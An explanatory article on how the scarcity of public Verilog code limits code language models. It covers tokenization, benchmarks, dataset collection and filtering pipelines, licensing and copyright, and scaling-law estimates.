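# Scarce open code for niche programming languages and its effect on language models, with Verilog as the main case

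## What a code model learns from, and what Verilog is

Large language models learn to write code mostly from public source code. Programmers have published millions of projects in Python and Java but only a few thousand, or a few hundred, in some newer and more specialised languages, and models write these languages less well. Researchers have studied this problem most in Verilog, the most widely used language for describing digital circuits. It also affects, to different degrees, Racket, a descendant of Lisp, and Gleam and MoonBit, two general-purpose languages whose first stable versions appeared in 2024. Researchers have tried four main remedies: training a model further on the little real code that exists, generating more code, letting the model learn from automatic tests, and supplying documentation and tools while it works.

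### Tokens, pre-training and fine-tuning

A language model processes text as tokens, which are short pieces such as words, parts of words or punctuation marks. A program called a tokenizer splits the text into tokens before the model runs. Tokenizers learn their vocabulary from a corpus, a collection of text or code gathered for training. They start from single characters or bytes and merge the fragments that most often appear next to each other. *On the Effect of Token Merging on Pre-trained Models for Code* (2025) gives the example of the function name "getUserDetails", which may become "get", "User" and "Details".

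Tokenizers choose these pieces by frequency, without regard to a programming language's grammar. *TokDrift* (Li, Deng and Nie, 2025) gives the example of ".factorial", which one tokenizer splits into ".factor" and "ial". With a space after the dot, the pieces become "." and " factorial", although a compiler treats both spellings alike. Across many such edits that don't change what the code does, the strongest of the nine models tested switched between a right and a wrong answer 6.09% of the time. In Verilog, the stock phrase that opens a typical clocked block, `always @ (posedge clk) begin`, takes up six tokens in the tokenizer of OpenAI's GPT-4o, according to *ML For Hardware Design Interpretability* (Baartmans, Ensinger and colleagues, 2025).

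Pre-training is the first and largest stage of training. The model receives a sequence of tokens and assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the training procedure adjusts the model's parameters so that the token that really follows becomes more probable. *Reinforcement Learning on Pre-Training Data* (2025) states the quantity to minimise for a sequence of n tokens:

loss = −(1/n) × Σ log p(token i | all tokens before i)

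If the model gave the correct token a probability of 0.9, that token adds about 0.1 to the sum. If the probability was 0.01, it adds about 4.6. Since every token in the corpus counts equally, the languages with the most text produce most of the adjustments. The Stack v2, the largest public corpus of code, covers 619 languages, but ten of them make up over 90% of it. It holds about 200 GB of Python and about 2 GB of Julia, a language for scientific computing, according to *Agnostics* (Boruch-Gruszecki, Zi and colleagues, 2025).

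Developers can also resume this kind of training on a finished model. Here, further pre-training means more next-token training on code from one language or field. This restriction matters because a general mix may not help with a niche language. For example, the mix in *AutoIndexer* (2026) gives 25% of its weight to source code. Python has the largest share of that code and the rest is JavaScript, Java, C++, TypeScript, C, Go and shell, so the code portion includes no Verilog or Racket.

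Fine-tuning uses a smaller set of examples, usually pairs of an instruction and a good answer, such as "write a four-bit counter with a reset" followed by the code. It turns a base model, which only continues text, into an instruct model, which carries out requests. *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026) describes a typical order of stages: pre-training, then fine-tuning on instruction data with steps at most a tenth as large as the biggest in pre-training, then a short stage of reinforcement learning. In the last stage, the model produces its own answers and receives a reward for good ones. Where a program can check an answer, the result of the check can serve as the reward, so the method needs no worked solutions.

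### A four-bit counter in Verilog

Verilog dates from 1984. Its extended successor, SystemVerilog, absorbed the Verilog standard in 2009, and engineers still use both names. The following module describes a circuit that counts from 0 to 15 and starts again:

```verilog
module counter4 (
    input  wire       clk,
    input  wire       rst,
    output reg  [3:0] count
);
    always @(posedge clk) begin
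        if (rst)
            count <= 4'd0;
        else
            count <= count + 4'd1;
    end
endmodule
```

A module is a circuit with named connections to the outside. This one has a clock input, a reset input and a four-bit output. The clock is a signal that alternates between 0 and 1 at a steady rate, and `posedge clk` means the moment it rises from 0 to 1. At each rise, the block sets `count` to 0 if the reset is 1 and otherwise adds one. Between rises, `count` keeps its value. Four bits can't hold a number above 15, so the count goes from 15 back to 0.

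The Verilog above describes circuit parts, a register that stores four bits and an adder whose output feeds it, although the text looks much like C. A C program is a list of instructions that a processor carries out in order. *A primer on digital circuit synthesis*, a chapter from the manual of the open-source hardware tool Yosys, illustrates the difference with the line `y <= a + b` inside a clocked block. A simulation performs the addition when the clock rises, but in the finished hardware an adder computes the sum all the time and the register only captures the result at each rise.

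The parts of a circuit also run at the same time. A design with twenty `always` blocks has twenty pieces of hardware running at once, and the order of the blocks in the file doesn't matter. The `<=` assignment evaluates its right-hand side immediately but delays the update until the end of the time step, so `a <= b; b <= a;` swaps the contents of two registers. In C, `a = b; b = a;` would leave both variables with the old value of `b`. Baartmans and colleagues warn that a model that has learned mostly from sequential languages may read such blocks as steps in a sequence.

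Engineers call this style of description the register-transfer level, or RTL. It specifies the registers and the logic between them at each clock tick, which can take a lot of text. Baartmans and colleagues counted the tokens in C and handwritten Verilog versions of four well-known algorithms from GitHub. The hash function SHA-256 took 2,683 tokens in C and 9,290 in Verilog, and an edge-detection filter took 557 and 2,031. The comparison uses only one pair of programs per algorithm, and the choice of program can matter a great deal, as with a matrix multiplication whose Verilog version was 73 times as long. Still, the Verilog was more than three times as long in all four cases, so a model has more text in which to make mistakes.

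### From module to verdict: simulation, synthesis and pass@1

Simulation runs a circuit description on an ordinary computer. Fandom's *Icarus Verilog* shows how to do this with the free simulator of the same name, using `iverilog` to compile the files and `vvp` to run the result. A module does nothing in a simulator unless something drives its inputs, so it needs a testbench. This is a second program, usually also in Verilog, that generates the clock, feeds inputs to the module and checks its outputs.

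Testbenches vary in how well they check a design. The one in the Icarus guide prints the counter's value whenever it changes and leaves a person to judge the result, so it can't grade thousands of answers automatically. The one in Verilog Guide's *Verilog Testbenches* runs a counter for twenty clock ticks, resets it, and prints PASS if the output is then zero. A broken module whose output stayed at zero throughout would also pass.

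Synthesis is the automatic conversion of a description into an equivalent circuit at a lower level. (It is unrelated to synthetic data.) YosysHQ's *Mapping to cell libraries* shows the process for a small counter. The tool first represents the design as coarse building blocks, then breaks these into generic logic gates, and finally replaces the gates with the parts available in a given manufacturing process, which in this example are only buffers, NOT, NAND and NOR gates, and one-bit registers. Only part of Verilog can be synthesized. A command that prints a message has no counterpart in hardware, and the tool must be able to unroll every loop completely. A module can therefore work correctly in simulation and still be impossible to build, and a benchmark that only simulates designs will not detect this.

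Benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with tests, usually report pass@1, the share of tasks that a model solves with its first answer. Suppose a model writes modules for five Verilog tasks. Three pass every test, one passes three tests out of four, and one does not compile. Pass@1 is 3/5, or 60%, because an almost correct module counts as a failure. Models pick their tokens partly at random, so careful studies repeat each task, often ten times or more, and average the results. If the model solves a task in three of ten attempts, that task counts as 0.3 of a solved task.

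The 1 in the name is the number of attempts. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021), which introduced the widely used HumanEval benchmark of handwritten Python problems, computed the general score pass@k, the chance that at least one of k answers is correct. With n answers, of which c are correct, the estimate is

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. For k = 1 this reduces to c/n. With three correct answers out of ten, pass@1 is 0.3 but pass@5 is 1 − 21/252, or about 0.92. The two figures describe the same model on the same task, so scores with different k do not compare.

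Scores from tests of different strictness aren't comparable either. *Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?* (2023) added many more tests per problem to HumanEval, and pass@1 fell by up to 19.3% with the same models and problems. The weaker tests had let wrong programs through, just as the zero-only check would pass a counter that never counts.

### High-, low- and no-resource languages

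Researchers sort programming languages by how much public code exists for them. The table gives the number of public GitHub repositories (project folders) for nine languages on 2 July 2025, from a study of Gleam and MoonBit by Giagnorio, Martin-Lopez and Bavota (2026), *No Resource, No Benchmarks, No Problem?*

| Language | Class | Public repositories |
|---|---|---|
| Python | high-resource | 21,500,000 |
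| Java | high-resource | 18,700,000 |
| R | low-resource | 981,000 |
| Lua | low-resource | 517,000 |
| Haskell | low-resource | 155,000 |
| Julia | low-resource | 81,000 |
| Racket | low-resource | 22,200 |
| Gleam | no-resource | 2,900 |
| MoonBit | no-resource | 400 |

A low-resource language has much less public code than Python or Java. A no-resource language has almost no code in a model's training data, either because the language is new or because a company keeps it private.

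The boundaries between resource classes are conventions. R has 44 times as many repositories as Racket, its neighbour in the same class, while Racket has fewer than eight times as many as Gleam, which is in a different class. Boruch-Gruszecki and colleagues set the line at 0.5% of publicly available code, but include Lua, which has 0.53% of The Stack v2. Joel, Wu and Fard (2024), in *A Survey on LLM-based Code Generation...*, count Rust as low-resource although it has about 3.5 million developers. They also include Ruby, which some earlier work had placed in a middle class.

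Whether a language counts as "no-resource" depends partly on the model's training cutoff. Among the models in the Gleam and MoonBit study, the latest known cutoff was March 2024. Before then, GitHub held 560 Gleam repositories and 7 MoonBit ones. A model with data up to mid-2025 could have learned from about five times as much Gleam.

Joel and colleagues class Verilog as a domain-specific language, meaning one designed for a single field of application, and public code in such languages tends to be scarce. Baartmans and colleagues report 1.2 million Verilog files on GitHub, compared with 95.4 million Python files. Even so, 1.2 million files is far too many for Verilog to count as a no-resource language. Current models have certainly been trained on some Verilog, so unfamiliarity with its grammar does not explain all their difficulties with it.

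### An unfamiliar language and an unfamiliar task

A model can fail a task because it doesn't know the language or because it doesn't know the subject, and a single pass@1 score does not separate the two. One task that Giagnorio and colleagues translated into MoonBit is to compute the volume of a cube. The problem is familiar from Python and Java exercises. Only the language is new, and it hardly matters here because the prompt supplies the function's first line and the remaining line, which multiplies the side by itself twice, reads the same in Java. But longer programs require grammar that the model has never seen.

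Baartmans and colleagues give an example of the reverse case. They showed GPT-4o mini, a small model from 2024, a Verilog module that combined four inputs with three AND operations to make one output and added three inputs together to make another. Asked which output lay on the critical path, the slowest route through the circuit, the model chose the chain of ANDs, which has more operations. The right answer was the sum, because an adder has to pass carries from bit to bit. The module's syntax was simple, but the model misjudged how long the hardware operations take, which the code does not specify. One question to one small, old model is weak evidence about models in general, but it illustrates a type of error that more examples of correct syntax would not obviously fix.

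Some tasks, however, are so common that a model may have been trained on their solutions. The four-bit counter is a stock exercise. Cortadella's *4-bit counter*, on a programming site for students, gives a two-sentence description and a list of inputs and outputs. A model that writes the counter correctly may be designing a circuit or reproducing one of many published copies. Researchers call it contamination when a benchmark's problems or solutions appear in a model's training data, and it inflates scores. The natural way to tell design from recall is to test models on tasks unlike their training data, but such tasks are hard to identify when developers do not publish their corpora.

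### Real, synthetic and mixed data

Real data is code that people wrote for their own purposes and someone later collected, such as the Verilog modules on GitHub. Synthetic data comes wholly or partly from a model or a conversion tool. At one extreme, a model generates both the task description and the code. Much of the Verilog data is partly real and partly synthetic, so it helps to specify which part is synthetic each time.

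Fine-tuning needs plain-language descriptions of code, but real Verilog seldom comes with them. For *VerilogDB* (2025), OpenAI's o3-mini wrote a summary of at most 40 words for every collected module. *OpenRTLSet* (2026) includes existing Verilog as well as Verilog that tools converted from human-written programs in C, C++ and VHDL (the other main hardware language).

When Baartmans and colleagues ran their C version of SHA-256 through a tool that translates C into Verilog, the output was 260,356 tokens long, 28 times the length of the handwritten Verilog. Code from these tools also tends to have long, unintelligible variable names. It may describe a correct circuit and still be a poor example of how engineers write Verilog.

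## Why little open Verilog exists and how a public corpus shrinks

Most Verilog belongs to companies that never publish it. A synthesis tool can turn a chip's RTL into gates almost automatically, so a competitor who obtained the source would have much of what the company paid its engineers to produce. *VeriLadder* (Rajabi, Yang and Patnaik, 2026) describes RTL as valuable intellectual property that its owners rarely release. *AutoVCoder* (2024) gives the same explanation and adds that individual designers treat their Verilog as an asset.

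Some of these designs are products themselves. A modern chip combines many components, and Baartmans and colleagues note that outside vendors develop some of them. Engineers call such a component an IP, short for intellectual property. A firm whose income comes from licensing a memory controller to chip makers has little reason to put the source code on GitHub.

There are also fewer chip designers than software engineers to write open code. Baartmans and colleagues list this alongside competition as a cause of the shortage, but they give no headcounts, so it is unclear how much of the gap each cause explains.

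Volunteers and universities publish some circuits, but not many. *VerilogDB* drew about 165 MB of raw Verilog from OpenCores, one of the oldest archives of open hardware designs, and filtering left 874 modules. *Large Language Model for Verilog Code Generation* (Yang, Zheng and colleagues, 2025), a survey of 102 papers, lists another training set taken from OpenCores, with 834 samples. *OpenRTLSet* left out the newer hardware languages Chisel, Veryl and Spade because GitHub held only a few hundred repositories for them, compared with tens of thousands for Verilog and VHDL.

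Much of the remaining public Verilog is teaching material. The training data for VeriGen, an early Verilog model, came from GitHub and textbooks, and *VerilogDB* describes it as mostly academic and textbook-style designs. HDLBits, a website of Verilog exercises, is one of the few sources of reliably structured problems, but Baartmans and colleagues note that these are mainly basic. The modules in *VerilogDB* itself come mostly from GitHub. When OpenAI's o3-mini sorted them into 13 classes, 46% were basic building blocks such as multiplexers and adders, and over 40% were other small designs of combinational or sequential logic. About 12% covered everything else, including cryptography and custom accelerators. Professional designs contain adders too, so these shares don't measure how much of the code is coursework, but a model trained on such data is trained on many examples of simple parts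 and few of complex ones.

### Files, repositories, modules and tokens

The size of the gap depends on what one counts. Baartmans and colleagues reported the number of files on GitHub in 2025. Raihan, Newman and Zampieri (2026), in *A Taxonomy of Programming Languages for Code Generation*, merged seven public code corpora, removed identical copies and counted the remaining files.

| Language | Files on GitHub (Baartmans and colleagues) | Files in seven merged corpora (Raihan and colleagues) |
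|---|---|---|
| Java | 155,000,000 | 56,933,829 |
| C++ | 104,000,000 | 43,175,936 |
| Python | 95,400,000 | 154,281,537 |
| Go | 24,100,000 | 9,301,819 |
| Verilog | 1,200,000 | 636,016 |
| SystemVerilog | 465,000 | 171,959 |

Python has about 80 times as many files as Verilog in the first count and about 240 times as many in the second. Merging corpora can inflate a count, because a file that changed between two crawls counts as two files. But this affects every language, so it doesn't explain why only Python has more files in the merged corpora than on GitHub. The counts are reliable only to about an order of magnitude.

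About one file in 1,200 in the merged corpora is Verilog, which ranks 79th among 646 languages, ahead of Julia (447,047 files) and Racket (197,694). VHDL has 451,684 files. Raihan and colleagues also list tokens for each language, but each figure is the file count multiplied by 10,000, so the token figures don't show how long the files are.

Other datasets report repositories or modules, and these units are not interchangeable because a repository can contain one Verilog file or thousands, and a file can contain several modules. *AutoVCoder* collected about a million raw modules from at most 20,000 repositories, or roughly 50 per repository. *OpenRTLSet* obtained 102,000 modules from 81,000 repositories, or 1.3 per repository. *AutoVCoder* counted every module extracted from the files, while *OpenRTLSet* counted only those left after cleaning.

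Size in bytes can also mislead. The 20,392 modules in *VerilogDB* take up 751 MB, or about 37 KB each on average. The median module has only 28 lines but the mean is 700, so a small number of very long modules must hold most of the text. Tokens are the most relevant unit because models train on them, but Verilog needs several times as many tokens as C for the same algorithm, so the same number of tokens describes fewer designs in Verilog.

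### From a crawl to a corpus

*The Stack v3*, which Hugging Face released in 2026 as the successor to The Stack v2, records the public code on GitHub in August 2025. Its full version holds 113.7 TB of code. The version meant for training holds 15.9 TB in 713 languages from 173 million repositories. That is about 4.9 trillion tokens, roughly nine times as many as in the training version of The Stack v2. Hugging Face lists Verilog's share in separate per-language files. The pipeline is well documented, and Verilog datasets follow the same steps with some additions.

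Hugging Face compiled a list of repositories from two public records of GitHub and downloaded one snapshot of each repository's main branch. It skipped forks (copies of a repository under another account) with fewer than five stars, along with binary files and files over 5 MB. The crawl covered 224 million repositories with 43.9 billion file entries but captured no content for 13.5 billion of those entries.

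**Language detection.** Hugging Face left out the content of another 14.8 billion entries because its software decoded them as text but could not recognise a language. Verilog is hard to identify by file ending because its files usually end in .v, as do those of Coq, a program for writing and checking mathematical proofs. The code counter described in *an informal survey of 10 million github bitbucket gitlab projects* generally sorts files by ending but makes an exception for endings that two languages share, with Verilog and Coq as its example. Raihan and colleagues sorted by ending and report 92,375 Coq files, about one in eight of their Verilog and Coq files together. An ending alone can't separate the two languages, so their Verilog figure may be somewhat too high or too low. Collectors who specialise in Verilog have an easier test, since a Verilog design must contain the keywords `module`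 and `endmodule`. *OpenRTLSet* split its files at these words.

Hugging Face's licence filter scans files with names such as LICENSE, COPYING or README and applies the result to every file in the same folder and its subfolders. It sorts files into permissive (the licence allows reuse with few conditions), unlicensed and non-permissive, and removes only the non-permissive ones. The unlicensed files have a doubtful legal status because their authors haven't given anyone permission to reuse them. The filter also ignores notices inside the code files. If a student copied a vendor's memory controller into a project with a permissive licence at the top level, the controller would count as permissive even if it began with a confidentiality notice. *OpenRTLSet* was stricter about missing licences and kept only repositories whose licences allow free academic and commercial use.

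**Near-duplicates.** Programmers copy files and change them slightly, so a search for identical files misses many copies. Hugging Face represents each file as the set of all sequences of five consecutive tokens in it. The similarity of two files A and B is the Jaccard index, the number of sequences they share divided by the number that occur in either:

J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

Comparing every pair among billions of files would take far too long, so the procedure gives each file a short signature. It applies 256 hash functions, which turn text into random-looking numbers, to all the sequences in the file and keeps the smallest number from each function. The chance that two files share the smallest number for a given function equals J, so the proportion of the 256 numbers that match estimates J. An index finds the files with similar signatures. Files with an estimate of at least 0.7 form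 a cluster, from which the training version keeps one file, chosen first by its repository's stars, then by forks, a permissive licence and age.

This method is less reliable for short files, and most public Verilog modules are short. In a 60-token module whose 56 five-token sequences are all different, changing one token in the middle changes five sequences. The original and edited versions then share 51 of 61 sequences, J is 0.84, and the filter removes one version. If two tokens far apart are changed, the versions share 46 of 66 sequences, J falls to 0.697, and both stay in the corpus. A copied exercise can therefore survive with two trivial edits, but the filter would discard one of two counters that differ only in their reset value, even though they are different circuits.

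Verilog datasets differ in how similar two modules must be to count as duplicates. PyraNet, one of the largest, discards modules with a Jaccard index above 0.9, according to Yang and colleagues. *VerilogDB* removes only identical files, so two files that differ by a single space both stay. This step removed about 12% of its modules, and near-copies probably remain.

**Netlists and testbenches.** A netlist is a list of the gates in a circuit and the wires between them, usually written by a synthesis tool. It is valid Verilog, but a model trained on netlists would learn to imitate the tool's output. The Stack v3 removes generated files of any language if they have a marker in the first five lines, and it also drops files with very long lines or very few letters. *VerilogDB* filters by name, removing files with endings such as `_netlist.v` and `_synth.v`, files with "tb" (for testbench) in the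 name, and simulation folders. Filtering by name takes little compute but would miss a netlist saved as `top.v`. Together with the removal of scripts, C programs and other material, these filters reduced about 30 GB of raw downloads to 2 GB.

**Syntax and synthesis.** *VerilogDB* discarded 62% of this filtered Verilog in its remaining steps. Removing identical files reduced it from 2,000 to 1,750 MB. Icarus Verilog then checked the syntax of each file, even if modules it refers to were missing, and 1,104 MB passed. This check removed more than any other step. Next, the synthesis tool Yosys tried to build each project as a whole, which left 767 MB. Projects typically failed because of delays (which have a meaning only in simulation), other unsupported constructs or missing files. A final format check left 751 MB.

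Even a module that passes synthesis can be faulty. Rajabi and colleagues show a real record in which three gates drive the same wire, leaving its value undefined whenever the gates disagree. Yosys synthesized the circuit with only a warning.

In the last step, a language model usually writes a description of each module. For *VerilogDB* this took days, and some descriptions were generic or wrong.

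### How OpenRTLSet lost 99% of its C and C++ repositories

*OpenRTLSet* addresses the shortage by adding code translated from other languages. Of its 131,000 modules, 102,000 come from Verilog on GitHub, 5,000 from VHDL and 24,000 from C and C++.

The C and C++ route began with 103,000 repositories that had suitable licences. Most software cannot become a circuit. A circuit has a fixed size, so it can't allocate more memory while it runs or support unlimited recursion, and a synthesis tool can't unroll a loop without a known number of iterations. A text filter therefore removed code with dynamic memory, pointers, `while` loops, recursion or jumps, which left about 12,000 repositories. Vitis HLS, a commercial tool that translates C and C++ into Verilog, succeeded with only about 1,000 of them. Some failed because they used standard C++ components that have no hardware equivalent, such as the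 `map` container.

About 1% of the repositories, 1,000 in all, produced modules, averaging about 24 each. These modules enlarged the dataset by 22%, but the gain in useful examples may be smaller because tool-written Verilog tends to be long and hard to read.

The losses in the other two routes are less clear. An open-source converter turned about 5,000 VHDL files into Verilog, and files that failed to convert were left out. For Verilog, *OpenRTLSet* reports 81,000 repositories at the start and 102,000 modules at the end, but no counts in between. The pipeline removed empty modules and modules whose descriptions were too long, repetitive or incomplete. It's hard to say whether these steps explain why so few modules per repository remained.

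### Sizes and terms of the Verilog datasets

A dataset that anyone can download may still not be free to use. The table combines dataset sizes and availability from Yang and colleagues with the usage terms that *OpenRTLSet* reports for itself and competing datasets.

| Dataset | Size | Origin of the code | Access and terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| VeriGen's data | 109,000 samples | GitHub and 70 textbooks | Public download |
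| MG-Verilog | 11,144 modules | Collected modules | Public download; not cleared for free commercial use |
| PyraNet | 692,000 samples | Mostly collected modules | Public download; restrictive licence, not cleared for free commercial use |
| *VerilogDB* | 20,392 modules (751 MB) | GitHub, OpenCores and university courses | No public download |
| *OpenRTLSet* | 131,000 modules | GitHub Verilog, plus translated VHDL, C and C++ | Public download; free for academic and commercial use |

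The terms for MG-Verilog and PyraNet come from a paper presenting a competing dataset, so a company should read the original licences before relying on them. The objection to PyraNet is that it contains ChatGPT output, which OpenAI's terms of service forbid customers to use for training competing models. A dataset can therefore be restricted because of its model-written part, even if all its Verilog is free. For this reason, *OpenRTLSet* used DeepSeek-R1, whose terms have no such clause, to write its descriptions.

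VeriGen's data includes text extracted from 70 Verilog textbooks with text recognition, and textbooks normally remain under their publishers' copyright. The data is available for download, but that doesn't settle whether a company may train on it.

Availability also changes over time. A 2025 survey by Yang and colleagues listed *OpenRTLSet* as closed, with 98,000 samples, so it seems to have grown and become public since then. Of the 34 Verilog training datasets in the survey, 12 were closed. Some of the closed datasets mix public code with proprietary designs, and NVIDIA trained its ChipNeMo assistant on internal chip-design documents that outsiders can't obtain.

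A dataset's size is a poor guide to how carefully its contents were checked. PyraNet has 34 times as many entries as *VerilogDB*, but Rajabi and colleagues report that its makers checked syntax and not synthesis, while several smaller sets had synthesis checks, including MetRex with 25,900 designs and VeriThoughts with 20,200.

### What is missing besides volume

#### Specifications

Few public modules come with a specification, a statement of what the module must do. In *VerilogDB*, 46% of modules contain no comments. Writing specifications by hand requires an understanding of circuits, and Baartmans and colleagues note that this rules out the usual platforms for hiring people to label data. Most datasets therefore rely on descriptions written by language models.

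These descriptions often leave out details that determine the circuit. For example, "a four-bit counter with a reset" could mean a counter that resets immediately or one that resets at the next rise of the clock.

Rajabi and colleagues measured how often this happens in RTLCoder, a set of about 27,000 instructions and modules, both written by GPT-3.5. They gave Claude Haiku 5.5 only the instruction and asked it to write the module. They then compared the result with the original using a formal equivalence checker, a program that proves whether two circuits always behave alike. Only 26.1% of the designs matched. After a rewriting procedure made the instructions more precise, the same model matched 78.2%, so vague or wrong instructions must have caused most of the failures, though the model itself may have caused some. RTLCoder contains no human-written modules, so the figure doesn't transfer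 directly to code from GitHub. But models usually write the descriptions of GitHub modules too, and few of the people who produce those descriptions have run a comparable check.

#### Whole projects

Engineers build a chip as a hierarchy, in which large modules contain smaller ones. Most datasets break up this hierarchy. *OpenRTLSet* saves every module as a separate file to focus training on individual components, and it removes the comments. Such files show how to write an adder but not how to connect it to the rest of a processor.

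Separate modules are also harder to check. *OpenRTLSet* found that only about 40% of the modules in MG-Verilog passed through Verilator, a tool that translates Verilog into C++ for simulation. The paper doesn't break down the causes, but references to absent modules are an obvious candidate. Missing dependencies were a common cause of failed synthesis in *VerilogDB*, which therefore keeps hierarchical designs and builds whole projects.

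Datasets that keep a module together with other files from its repository are small. Yang and colleagues list one, RTL-Repo, with 2,920 training samples. Its task is to predict a line of code given other files from the same repository, and it uses repositories with 4 to 24 Verilog files. The Stack v3 groups all files by repository, so it could supply more such data.

#### Testbenches

Verification, the work of showing that a design is correct, takes up to 70% of the time in a chip design cycle, according to Baartmans and colleagues. Almost none of this work reaches the training data. Collectors usually remove testbenches because they contain constructs that tools can't synthesize, which a model might learn to use in its designs. This also removes the only evidence of what the original engineer expected the module to do.

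Yang and colleagues found testbenches in 17 of 19 public benchmarks but in only three of the more than 30 training datasets. Models are therefore tested on how their code behaves after training mostly on untested code. Two of the three datasets with testbenches come from the VeriCoder project, which used a language model to write the tests and a simulator to run them.

#### Bugs and fixes

Baartmans and colleagues cite figures that put debugging at about 44% of verification time, more than twice the share of any other task. Public corpora contain very little of this work. For The Stack v3, Hugging Face took a single snapshot of each repository and left out its history, issues (reports of problems) and pull requests (proposed changes). A model can learn from it what a finished file looks like but not what was wrong with the previous version.

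Collections of commits (recorded changes to code) could fill this gap, but they contain hardly any hardware code. One collection hosted by Hugging Face includes about 76 KB of SystemVerilog, which would fit on a few dozen printed pages, and 16 KB of VHDL.

Cleaning a dataset can also destroy evidence of why designs fail. Most Verilog datasets drop modules that fail a check without recording the reason. For MetRex, a language model repaired the designs that failed synthesis, and Rajabi and colleagues object that a repair removes this evidence. They kept the failing designs from RTLCoder and PyraNet and labelled each with one of 55 kinds of error and the line where it occurred. These labels cover only mistakes that stop a synthesis tool. A counter that builds correctly but resets to the wrong value would go unnoticed without a specification or testbench to compare it with.

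### Copyright and copied designs

Companies regard RTL as an asset, so a model that reproduces someone's design can create legal trouble for whoever uses the output. Licence filters reduce this risk, but they depend on people attaching the correct licence to each file.

FreeV, a model based on Meta's Llama 3.1, was built to reduce copying. Its makers screened the licences in their Verilog corpus, removed duplicates and then further pre-trained the model on what was left. Yang and colleagues report that the model's output infringed copyright significantly less often as a result, with no loss of code quality. Removing duplicates may itself help, since a model is more likely to memorise a text that appears many times in its training data.

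The size of the benefit depends on how one detects an infringement, and the survey criticizes the usual methods. They compare the surface of two texts, for example by cosine similarity, which measures how closely two lists of numbers computed from the texts point in the same direction. A copy with renamed signals and rearranged blocks could escape detection even though it describes the same circuit. False alarms can also occur, because two engineers who implement the same standard interface will write similar port lists without copying. A low measured rate therefore shows only that the model seldom repeats protected text. To find copied circuits, Yang and colleagues call for tests that compare what the designs do and for records of where each training example came from.

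Design owners can also try to make their work traceable. RTLMarker, another system in the survey, hides a signature in Verilog code through small changes, such as encoding parameters differently or adding redundant logic. The signature survives synthesis, so an owner can look for it in the netlist as well as the source code. This helps only with designs marked before they leak, and most of the Verilog already on GitHub is unmarked.

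## How performance depends on the amount of code and on related languages

GitHub holds about 93 times as many Java files as Verilog and SystemVerilog files combined, according to Baartmans and colleagues, but a model's performance doesn't fall in proportion to the amount of code. Researchers estimate the effect of corpus size with scaling laws, which are formulas fitted to the results of many training runs. Similar experiments measure how far code in one language can make up for missing code in another.

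### The scaling law

The most widely used formula, the Chinchilla law, takes its name from a language model that DeepMind built in 2022:

loss = (N_c / N)^a + (D_c / D)^b + L∞

The loss is the average penalty per token on code outside the training data, computed the same way as the pre-training loss. N is the number of model parameters, and D is the number of training tokens. The constants N_c and D_c set the size of the two terms, and the exponents a and b determine how quickly each term shrinks as the model or the corpus grows. L∞ is the irreducible loss, which remains however large the model and corpus become. Some loss is unavoidable because programmers make arbitrary choices, such as whether to call a signal `count` or `cnt`.

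Only the middle term, the data term, depends on the amount of code. If the corpus shrinks by a factor of 93, this term grows by a factor of 93^b, which is about 3.9 for an illustrative b of 0.3. With the same b, halving the term takes about ten times as much code.

Luo, Zheng and colleagues (2025) measured b = 0.298, close to the value of 0.3, in *Scaling Laws for Code*. They trained 117 models with 0.2 to 3.8 billion parameters on 2 to 128 billion tokens from public GitHub repositories and tested them on production code from a private codebase. By their fitted constants, a model with a billion parameters and 128 billion training tokens has a model term of 0.023, a data term of 0.037 and an irreducible loss of 0.219, for a total loss of 0.279. With 93 times less code, the data term rises to 0.143 and the total to 0.385. The probability the model typically assigns to the correct next token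 falls from about 0.76 to about 0.68.

This difference in loss accumulates over the hundreds of tokens in a module, but no formula converts loss into pass@1. A model can predict nearly every token of a counter well and still get the reset value wrong.

The irreducible loss is less certain than the rest of the calculation. Luo and colleagues also fitted a more flexible formula, in which the benefit of extra data depends on the size of the model. It matched their runs slightly better, with an average error of 0.82% instead of 1.03%, and its irreducible loss was zero.

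Luo and colleagues also asked how to divide a fixed amount of computation between a larger model and more data. The usual rule for ordinary text is about 20 tokens per parameter. They trained three code models with the same computation, and the one with about 150 tokens per parameter (2.27 billion parameters and 341 billion tokens) had a lower loss than those with 20 and 424. They attribute code's greater need for data to repetition, because a model learns the common patterns early and then needs much more code to encounter new ones.

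By these ratios, training a model from scratch on Verilog alone isn't practical. The cleaned Verilog in *VerilogDB* takes up 751 MB, which is about 230 million tokens if its files have as many tokens per byte as those in The Stack v3. That is enough for a model with 1.5 million parameters at 150 tokens per parameter, or 12 million parameters at 20 tokens per parameter. The smallest models in the experiments had 200 million parameters.

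### Seven languages trained separately

Luo and colleagues trained on many languages at once, so their results can't show whether languages differ. Yang, Guo and colleagues (2025) trained models on one language at a time in *Scaling Laws for Code*, a separate paper with the same main title. They used Python, Java, JavaScript, TypeScript, C#, Go and Rust, with ten model sizes from 0.1 to 3.1 billion parameters and six corpus sizes from 2 to 64 billion tokens, for 420 runs in all. They fitted the Chinchilla law separately for each language. The table gives the fitted values from the conference version (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026).

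| Language | Model exponent (a) | Data exponent (b) | Irreducible loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| C# | 0.321 | 1.350 | 0.288 |
| Java | 0.447 | 1.129 | 0.397 |
| Rust | 0.643 | 1.297 | 0.397 |
| Go | 0.845 | 1.149 | 0.414 |
| TypeScript | 0.439 | 1.303 | 0.518 |
| JavaScript | 0.692 | 1.247 | 0.554 |
| Python | 0.221 | 1.217 | 0.566 |

Of the seven languages, C# has the lowest irreducible loss and Python the highest. With unlimited data and parameters, the typical probability of the correct next token would be about 0.75 in C# and 0.57 in Python. Yang, Guo and colleagues attribute this to how strict the languages are. C# requires programmers to declare types and has consistent naming conventions, so much of the text is predictable, while Python leaves more to individual style. Models usually pass more tests in Python than in C#, so a low irreducible loss doesn't mean that a language is easy to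 program in. Verilog has many stock phrases, so its tokens could also turn out to be predictable while models still design faulty circuits in it.

Yang, Guo and colleagues write that interpreted languages gain more from scale than compiled ones, and that Python has the highest exponents for both model size and data. Their own fitted values contradict this. Python's model exponent is the lowest of the seven languages, and its data exponent is the fifth highest. Rust, their example of a language that gains less, has higher exponents than Python for both. The fitted irreducible losses do follow the order they describe.

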